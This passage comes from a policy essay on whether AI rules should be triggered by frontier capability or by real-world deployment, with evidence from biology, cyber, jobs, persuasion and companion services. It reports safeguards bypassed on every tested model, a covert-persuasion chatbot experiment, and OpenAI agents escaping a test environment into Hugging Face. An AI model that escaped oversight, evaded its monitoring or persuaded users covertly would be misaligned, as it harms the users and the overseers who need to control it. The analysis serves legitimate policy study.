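Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that next step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked independently for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the tasks, and they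 had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks were based on skills a person would need to make a virus. The main result was that four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the models did not give novices a clear advantage in the laboratory.

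The result does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one, but far fewer people finished. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a real tripling.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as they did for writing protocols in AISI's study, about 19 of the 77 participants (25%) would have finished instead of four. The upper end of Hong's 95% confidence interval corresponds to about 17%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and volunteers, but it suggests that much of the help with planning did not carry over to finishing the work.

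### Partial progress and older models

Other results from the trial are more favourable to the models. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest on one core task, which 68.8% of the model group completed, about six days sooner on average than the internet group, of whom 55.3% completed it. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Because the trial compared several tasks and counted participants in two ways, one such result could be due to chance.

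Participants with models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

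The models were least helpful when a task required exact details. Participants using them made their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

More worryingly, AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The finding includes no comparison with novices who had no model, and the heavier users may have been more determined. On the task where Hong and colleagues could check whether heavier use predicted success, it did not.

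Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project. The models also ran without the safety filters that developers put on public products. Those filters hinder misuse, but AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Getting around those against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

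However, the trial may understate how much newer models would help. It ended in August 2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only in its last few weeks. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes about materials and give better advice from photographs, though 40% of the participants with models never uploaded any. People with some scientific training might also gain more than novices, which is one reason to test different kinds of users separately. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

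For mid-2025 models, the demonstrations predicted written work well but were a poor predictor of completed laboratory work. That is reassuring about the risk from an untrained person using a chatbot at that time, but a regulator would need to repeat the trial with current models before relying on its result in 2027.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In cybersecurity, the demonstration that attracted the most attention came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6. By the announcement, it had found thousands of serious flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software.

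According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also considered the model "strikingly capable" of exploiting flaws, which means using them to attack a system. If Anthropic had released it to everyone at once, attackers could have used it to find and exploit flaws before software makers repaired them. The company therefore withheld the model to give the industry time to prepare. It also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model that customers could not buy.

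Project Glasswing gave defenders access during that time. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the project's members and reports that Anthropic provided $100 million in credits for using the model. About 50 partners had access at first, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), and Anthropic expanded the project in June. In October it combined Glasswing with another security programme and created three levels of access, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

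Anthropic deliberately gave defenders access to the model before others. The project therefore tests Toner's adaptation buffer in practice, at least for the kind of software its members examined.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The public results cover only part of the project. Anthropic reports some of its findings to the people who maintain open-source programs, and keeps a public ledger of those findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. The figures are from 2 November, almost seven months after the launch.

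| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

The remaining 193 had not yet been reported to the maintainers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity notes that since early September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total but only 15 fixes. He suspects the original announcement was partly marketing.

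The figure of 217 probably understates the number of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German-language analysis, compares it with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have fixed, including those they fixed without replying to the report. Even by that count, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the 5,087 findings reported to them. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found with the model and repaired in their own products. Both critics also have commercial interests, because VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and KIberblick runs a small flaw-finding service.

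Some unfixed reports also describe no real danger. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything it found. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the reports he received from Anthropic and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones.

Checking is slow because people have to do it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Language models' success rate on one academic test of finding flaws rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The number of people able to check the results did not grow nearly as fast.

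AI can also help write the repairs, but less reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved, and some repairs passed the tests without removing the underlying fault. The six flaws were unusually difficult, so the models might do better on easier ones, but maintainers still have to examine AI-written repairs carefully.

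Glasswing thus gave defenders time and a very good search tool, but not enough people to check and repair what the tool found. In the hospital example, the 12 months needed to put defences in place would shrink only if the hospitals and their suppliers could also repair software faster.

### What attackers used

The demonstration correctly predicted a surge in the discovery of flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for the year by 13 November, more than twice the 48,150 that another tracker recorded for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to searches using AI. But only 442 of the recorded flaws, less than 0.5%, are credited to Anthropic. Most of the increase therefore came from people using other tools, and it happened even though Mythos Preview was restricted.

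Attackers exploited far fewer flaws. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for the year, and the exploited share stayed near 1.4%. But if the total doubles while that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

The percentage is uncertain. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploited flaws, deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. The number recorded has grown partly because more organisations may now register flaws, which does not affect how many flaws attackers use. A stable percentage could therefore hide a rise in exploitation, or a change in record-keeping could make a rise seem larger than it is.

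Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a narrower count by the company's threat researchers. They found 141 flaws that became public and came under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase from about 11 a month to about 18. Neither count measures damage, since a flaw that attackers use against thousands of hospitals counts the same as one they use against a single office.

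Attackers are also getting faster. According to VulnCheck, the median time from when a flaw is published to when it is exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study published flaws and patches than to discover new flaws. A patch shows an attacker what was wrong with the old version, and anyone who hasn't installed it is still exposed.

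One case shows how a defensive discovery can lead to attacks. A research agent from Hacktron AI autonomously found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and within a week five more groups were doing so. The discovery was still useful because BeyondTrust could repair a flaw that someone else might have found in secret, but customers had only a few days to install the repair.

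Attackers have rarely exploited the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of only two exploited out of 442, when a share of 1.4% would have meant about six. Many of the 442 are recent, so attackers may not have used them yet. In Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026), a VulnCheck researcher says that AI has so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them.

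These figures are weaker evidence about what attackers could do with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had not given them access to it. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind on hacking, as Barry estimates, an equivalent that anyone could download would have appeared only in October or November. The figures for 2026 therefore mostly cover a period when attackers had weaker models.

### The comparison with earlier bug-finding tools

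Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, base their long-run optimism about cybersecurity on earlier tools that searched for flaws automatically. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and record which ones make it crash. Symbolic execution tools work out which inputs would send a program down each possible path through its code.

These tools came to be used mainly for defence, and people working on defence funded much of their development. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models are a real improvement, but ask whether the added ability justifies extraordinary restrictions, given that society absorbed the earlier and perhaps larger step from manual to automated searching.

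The comparison between AI models and fuzzers works well for finding flaws. Maintainers who use fuzzers already know the problem of receiving more reports than they can handle, and government priority lists already direct defenders to the flaws that attackers use. The comparison works less well for exploiting flaws. After a fuzzer reports a crash, a skilled person has to work out whether it is useful to an attacker and write a program to exploit it. A model that can also do that work removes this obstacle. An agent could go further and use the exploit to break into a system, choosing each step according to what it finds.

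OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Harm can therefore occur before a model is released.

AISI notes that its self-contained hacking tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. In a more realistic test on a network of computers, models released by October 2025 completed the easiest of the first three stages increasingly often, but seldom completed the other two. Newer models may do better, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a model that finds a flaw can also carry out a whole attack unnoticed.

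Kapoor and Narayanan's history is a good reason to give defenders these tools quickly. It is a weaker reason to expect the same balance between attack and defence, because the earlier tools left people to do most of the rest of an attack, and AI can now do some of that work.

### Physical work and the speed of an attack

Demonstrations predicted practice better in cybersecurity than in biology. The surge in discovered flaws came within months, and exploitation became more frequent and faster, though it has grown much less than one might expect from the number of discoveries alone. In biology, models helped novices much more with written plans than with finished laboratory work.

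The main reason is that software lets a model act directly on its target. An agent can attack a copy of a program, see within seconds whether it worked, and change its approach. Thousands of copies of the agent can do this at once. In a laboratory, a person has to obtain the right materials, handle them correctly and often wait days for a result. If the experiment fails, the person may not know which step went wrong, and the model can only work with what that person noticed and reported.

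The need for physical work makes success less likely, but a model's help can still matter. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of producing a workable plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 1%. If a model raises the chance of a workable plan to 54% and leaves the chance of carrying it out unchanged, the overall chance rises to 2.7%. Most attempts would still fail, but the increase could matter a great deal among thousands of people. A trial with 153 participants could not reliably detect it.

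Biology and cybersecurity also differ in whom the slow steps hold back. In biology they mostly hold back the attacker, so society has some protection even when a model's knowledge is far ahead of what a novice can do. In cybersecurity many of them hold back the defender, who has to check a report and repair the program without breaking it. The defender then has to get every customer to install the new version, since an attacker needs only one who hasn't.

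This difference could shrink if attackers could give the physical work to someone else or to a machine. Hong and colleagues caution that their estimate does not cover models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Such tools could let a person with poor manual skills benefit from much more of what a model knows. Regulators should therefore track access to automated laboratories as well as models' test scores.

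## Which harms each choice misses or exaggerates

An attacker may need only one success, so what most users achieve is a poor guide to misuse. Most other harms from AI build up from many small failures, or from products that work well. Two simple formulas, used here with invented numbers, show which harms depend on the best systems and which depend on how widely people use ordinary ones.

### Two models of harm

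Routine harm comes from mistakes in everyday use:

harm = uses × failure rate × cost per failure

Suppose people hold 100 million medical consultations a year with a widely used chatbot, and it gives a seriously wrong answer in 1% of them. That makes a million errors, and at an average cost of $300 each, the harm is $300 million. If the best model makes such errors only 0.1% of the time, a regulator who relied on its score would expect 100,000 errors, a tenth of the true number.

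A fair estimate also accounts for what people would have done without the chatbot. If they would have made errors 1.2% of the time with a search engine, the chatbot prevents a net 200,000 errors a year.

Rare catastrophe needs another formula, because one success is enough. If n attackers each have a chance p of succeeding, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 200 attackers and a 0.5% chance each, the result is about 63%, although the average attempt fails.

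The catastrophe formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 200 attackers followed the same plan, and that plan worked either for everyone or for no one, the chance of at least one success would be only 0.5%, but if it did work, all 200 would succeed. The average number of successes is one whether or not the attempts are independent.

A more capable model raises p, each attacker's chance of causing a catastrophe, and wider access usually raises n, the number of attackers. Doubling p from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance of a catastrophe from 63% to 87%, while cutting n from 200 to 20 instead lowers it to about 10%. A regulator needs to estimate both p and n to choose between triggers. A frontier trigger, which applies to the most advanced systems, mainly addresses p, while a deployment trigger, which depends on how many people use a system and for what, is better suited to n.

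### Jobs

Job losses grow with AI use, but they fit the routine formula awkwardly because they come from AI's successes. For example, a company replaces its support staff with a chatbot because the chatbot works well enough.

Demonstrations can suggest large job losses. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks about 10 people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work. The council had roughly 35 staff when he ran it. He also built a system that produced a 65-page economics paper in about six hours, but he judged the paper too weak for a mid-level journal. Furman was estimating what AI can do, not proposing cuts, and he considers meetings, testimony and persuasion harder to automate.

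National employment figures show nothing on that scale. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab, which regularly updates its analysis of AI and American jobs, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. The lab also tracks the mix of occupations. If AI were automating jobs at scale, its researchers wrote for Brookings, a Washington think tank, fewer people would work in the jobs most at risk. They found that the mix was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, and by October 2026 changes in it still didn't clearly follow AI's spread.

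Stable total employment can hide harm to one group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, revised August 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers. It too finds no widespread displacement. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

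Most of this gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It is concentrated in occupations where AI mostly substitutes for human work, and it persists when the researchers exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates. However, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of it began before generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present it as an early indicator, not proof that AI is the cause. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

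*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, finds that employment among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after adding people outside the official count who say they want a job. These results may conflict less than they seem to, since a graduate who settles for a badly paid job does not count as unemployed.

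A larger estimate is harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that puts American white-collar employment 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, below its pre-pandemic trend. The report's researchers say employers never hired the missing workers in the first place. They accept that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. White-collar employment has also been falling since April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, when few employers could have reorganised around AI.

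According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, worldwide call-centre headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year falls from 2009 until then. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing. Only 10.8% of workers who leave call centres move to better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

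Other reports find growth. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.9 million people and is still expanding. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports that overseas call-centre employment is still rising fast. Companies may be moving work to cheaper countries while needing fewer people overall, which would fit Revelio Labs' finding that the decline started in rich countries. The Philippine figure includes information technology and other office services, so it doesn't show what is happening in call centres alone.

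A policy triggered by what the best systems have been shown to do would suggest much larger and faster job losses than the figures show, and it could miss the effect of an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about late parcels. A policy triggered by what widely used systems do in practice would do better, but only if officials looked at hiring by age and occupation as well as layoffs and the unemployment rate.

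### Persuasion

AI is very persuasive in survey experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But such experiments measure what happens after a persuasive conversation begins, and chatbot users may never start one.

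*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion both during everyday chatbot use and in a single dedicated conversation. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

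The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction argued (95% confidence interval 17 to 25). Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on that question could be zero. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged economic discussion. When it did argue, it usually had room for only a few sentences in a chat about, say, household budgets. Velez and colleagues estimate that the views of people who received these covert arguments moved less than a fifth as far as the views of those who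 had the sustained, open conversation.

A frontier trigger based on survey experiments would therefore exaggerate the danger from everyday use. It could also single out the wrong models. The covert chatbot ran partly on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model its developer had already replaced. In a separate test, one open conversation with that model changed people's views substantially.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users who can vote. If it openly tries to persuade 1% of them and shifts their support by 21 points, about 21,000 people change sides. If the company instead instructs the chatbot to argue covertly with everyone, a 1-point shift would move 100,000 people. That could decide a close election, though the experiment's results are also consistent with no shift.

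Real users might also encounter fewer covert arguments, because the study paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. Velez and colleagues also chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade. But a determined company could argue more forcefully or train its model to persuade.

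Covert persuasion can also hurt a company commercially, since people in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Auditors could also look for covert persuasion by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. Only such a check could show whether a company was trying to influence people, because user counts measure how many people it could influence.

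### Companion services

Companion services let people chat with AI characters, often for company or entertainment. Character.AI, one of the best known, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families had sued the company, saying that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its service. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court notice in which a coalition of state attorneys general said the service had more than 20 million monthly users. The attorneys general accuse the company of marketing the service as harmless entertainment despite knowing of serious safety risks.

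A frontier trigger could easily miss a company like this. Its chief executive said it had moved away from building its own models and increasingly relied on open ones such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, according to the news site Futurism. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, so a service built on another company's model would probably fall outside it. The EU's count of registered users also applies to models, so it could draw attention to DeepSeek or Meta, but not to the company that designed the characters and decided who could talk to them.

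A deployment trigger could cover the service itself, but average results would reveal little about rare harms. Suppose a service seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year (an invented rate). Among 20 million users, that is 200 people a year. A survey of 1,000 users would have a 99% chance of including none of them, and might well find that most people enjoyed the product. Regulators would learn more from complaints, medical reports and records of dangerous conversations.

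Those sources would still not establish how often the service causes harm. In any group of 20 million people, some will hurt themselves whether or not they use a chatbot, and unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out an AI companion. To isolate the service's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use such services, and the lawsuits don't provide that comparison. WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with the family of a teenager who died, but a settlement doesn't determine what caused a death.

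### Many users of one model

Multiplying the failure rate by the number of systems gives the average number of failures, but not whether they happen together. Suppose 1,000 banks each use AI to approve payments, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, so that an average of ten banks a year have one. If the systems fail independently, the number will almost never exceed 25, and customers can turn to other banks. If every bank uses the same model and a single flaw affects them all, each year there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance that all 1,000 banks fail at once. The average is still ten, but the second situation is far more dangerous because customers would have no working bank to turn to.

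Goemans and colleagues use "monoculture" for a market dominated by one or a few models, so that a subtle flaw appears everywhere. Testing the model could reveal the flaw, but not how much damage it would do, because that depends on who relies on the model.

Impact assessments miss the risk created when many companies rely on the same AI model. Each bank examines its own payments, staff and customers, and may correctly conclude that its risk is small, but none has to find out which models its competitors use. Counting each product's users doesn't solve this either, because ten products from ten companies may all run on the same open-weight model. A regulator would need to know which model each important service runs on.

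Models from different companies can also have similar flaws. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) warns that a technique for getting past one developer's safeguards may work on other developers' similar systems before any single company can respond through its own review. The paper compares this with banking before 2008, when supervisors examined individual banks but paid too little attention to risks building up across the banking system. The comparison is plausible, but there is still little evidence of a large failure of this kind in AI.

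### Harm without outside users

A model with no customers can still cause harm, but a measure of reach can easily hide this. Mehta's proposed score, for example, multiplies a model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, both scored from 0 to 1. Reach is the share of other systems and users that the model could affect if it pursued the wrong goals.

Suppose an internal model has a compute value of 100, full autonomy of 1 and a reach of 0.001, because only a small team runs it in a closed test environment. Multiplying these values gives a score of 0.1. An older public chatbot with a compute value of 10, an autonomy of 0.2 and a reach of 1 scores 2, twenty times as much. Mehta recognises this problem and sets a minimum reach for any model above a capability threshold. If the minimum were, for example, 0.05, the internal model would score 5 and rank above the chatbot.

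The minimum is a sensible correction, but the result depends largely on the value someone chooses for it. Reach can also change within minutes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers, and before they escaped, any estimate of their reach would have been close to zero.

For loss of control, the n in the catastrophe formula is better understood as the number of model runs than as the number of users. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. If each agent in a project of that size had a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking out of its environment, the chance of at least one escape would be about 10%. The rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that each agent's chance of escape is independent of the others', which is doubtful because copies of one model tend to behave alike.

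Rules triggered by what the best systems have been shown to do suit the risk of a model escaping better than rules triggered by widespread deployment, provided that they cover models developers use internally. But they can exaggerate the risk by treating the ability to escape as a tendency to escape. A model might be able to disable its monitoring but almost never try. To learn how often it tries, a developer has to examine what its agents do in real work, which is evidence about how systems behave in use.

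Assessing the risk from AI-assisted AI research also requires evidence from inside the company. A few hundred researchers using a model could make AI improve faster than people can make it safe, even if the company had no customers. Neither user numbers nor test scores measure how much the model helps these researchers.

### The cost of relying too heavily on one measure

Delaying a better model does harm that the routine formula can estimate. Suppose a new medical model would cut serious errors from 1% of consultations to 0.5%, and a government holds it back for six months because of what it can do in biology. At 100 million consultations a year, 50 million would take place during the delay, with 250,000 serious errors that the new model would have avoided. The delay could still be right if it made an epidemic much less likely. But the people affected by those errors will probably never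 know that a better model existed, so officials may hear little about them.

A government that focuses too much on the frontier can also prepare for the wrong problem. If ministers expected AI to put most office workers out of work, they might concentrate on cash payments. So far, there is more evidence of young people struggling to get a first job than of job losses on that scale. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants full employment to take priority over cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

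Policy that relies too heavily on deployment can exaggerate the risk from widely used systems and, worse, miss rare catastrophes. A grammar checker with 50 million users could face heavier duties than a far more dangerous model with 50 users. Rare catastrophes can also be years apart. If 20 attackers a year each had a 0.5% chance of success, there would be a 61% chance that none succeeded in five years. A regulator who looked only at harm in use would probably conclude that the risk was negligible and spend the money elsewhere.

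The table compares the likely errors for each harm, assuming that a regulator uses only one of the two triggers.

| Harm | What a frontier trigger gets wrong | What a deployment trigger gets wrong | How sure the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in everyday use | Misses older models that people rely on, and may delay better ones | Confuses popularity with harm unless someone measures failures | Strong that errors are common, weak on the total harm |
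| Biological misuse | Overstates what a novice can finish in a laboratory | Misses the rare attacker who succeeds | Moderate for mid-2025 models, weak for current ones |
| Cyberattacks | Overstates how many new flaws attackers will use | Responds after attackers already have the tools | Strong that AI finds more flaws, moderate on attacks |
| Job losses | Predicts large, sudden losses and misses ordinary chatbots | Misses people whom employers never hire, if it counts only layoffs | Moderate that young workers are losing ground, weak that AI is the cause |
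| Political persuasion | Assumes that users will sit through a persuasive conversation | Shows how many people a company could reach, but not whether it is trying to persuade them | Strong for one issue over eight weeks, weak for elections |
| Harm from companion services | Misses services that run on other companies' models | Averages hide rare but severe cases | Serious allegations, but no reliable rate |
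| Shared dependence | Tests each model without regard to who relies on it | Examines each organisation or product separately | Sound in theory, with little direct evidence from AI |
| Loss of control | Mistakes an ability for a tendency, and misses internal models if it covers only public ones | Rates a model without customers as almost harmless | Strong that smaller incidents happen, very uncertain for a catastrophe |
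| Runaway AI research | Test scores don't show how much a developer's staff gain | Customer numbers are irrelevant | Moderate that AI speeds up research, weak on where this leads |

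## How regulators of other dual-use technologies have chosen

Governments faced similar choices long before they regulated AI. Most of the precedents concern dual-use technologies, which have both civil and military uses or can do serious harm as well as good. American regulators have based their rules on a computer's speed, the length of an encryption key, the satellite images that rivals already sell, the results an experiment could produce, and the software flaws that attackers are using.

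### Supercomputers and the rising limit

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to communist countries. By the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export computers above a set speed, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Officials calculated this speed from the hardware, without running a program on it. Like training compute today, the figure was easy to work out in advance but was only a rough guide to what someone could do with the machine.

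The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study of where the limit should be. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that the controls made sense only if some important military problem required a powerful computer, a hostile country was capable of working on that problem, and governments could control sales of the computer.

They used these conditions to derive a range for the limit. The limit had to be above the speed of any computer that hostile countries already had, or that manufacturers sold in too large numbers and through too many dealers to control. It also had to be below the speed that sensitive uses needed. If widely available computers were fast enough for every sensitive use, there was no valid limit.

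In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of sensitive research uses started at about 7,000, and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would therefore have worked that summer. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Because a limit of 6,000 would soon have restricted computers that anyone could get, they recommended a review at least once a year.

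The computing power needed for a given task also tends to fall as programmers find better methods, much as the cost of a given AI capability falls. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, mention that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. Computers more than four times as fast were already too common to control in 1995.

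The table compares the limits with the computers of the time. The figures up to 1994 are the official definition of a high-performance computer, and the later ones are the limits for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Computers on the market or in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | By early 1993, Silicon Graphics was building workstations above the limit |
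| February 1994 | 1,500 | By mid-1995, computers of 4,000 to 5,000 were too common to control |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Forecast for 1997: computers of about 7,500 too common to control |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Clusters of ordinary computers had reached about 70,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | In 2004, most new desktop computers had 6,000 to 12,000 |

An ordinary desktop computer from 2004 was at least four times as fast as the limit set in 1994. The limit rose almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year.

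Officials often updated the export threshold for computers late. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. Goodman and colleagues observe that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up. Congress then made revision harder with a 1997 law, which required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as Russia or China. The president could raise that figure only six months after justifying the change to Congress. If computer speed doubles every year, computers become about 40% faster during that wait.

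A more basic problem was that the limit applied to single machines. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, explains in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster whose combined speed was well above the limit. Running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, the staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand, so an inexperienced owner would have got less from a cluster than its speed suggested.

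It is less clear that the limits were always too strict. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) criticised Goodman and colleagues for calling computers uncontrollable on little evidence. The auditors also found that foreign companies sold few comparable machines to Russia or China. After the 1996 increase in the limits, licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained IBM computers. The 2002 increase relied partly on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be common. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the auditors later found that only one of ten companies they surveyed had such a server.

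A weapons programme also needed more than computing power. GAO describes an Energy Department study which concluded that the value of a fast computer depended heavily on having data from real nuclear tests. China had such data and stood to gain the most. A country building a simple first bomb could manage with personal computers. An export limit on fast computers could therefore slow an advanced programme without slowing a new one.

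In 1998, the follow-up study *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* judged the controls still viable but "much weaker than in the past". Two years later, American experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated measure. In December 2005, the countries that coordinate export controls agreed to replace it.

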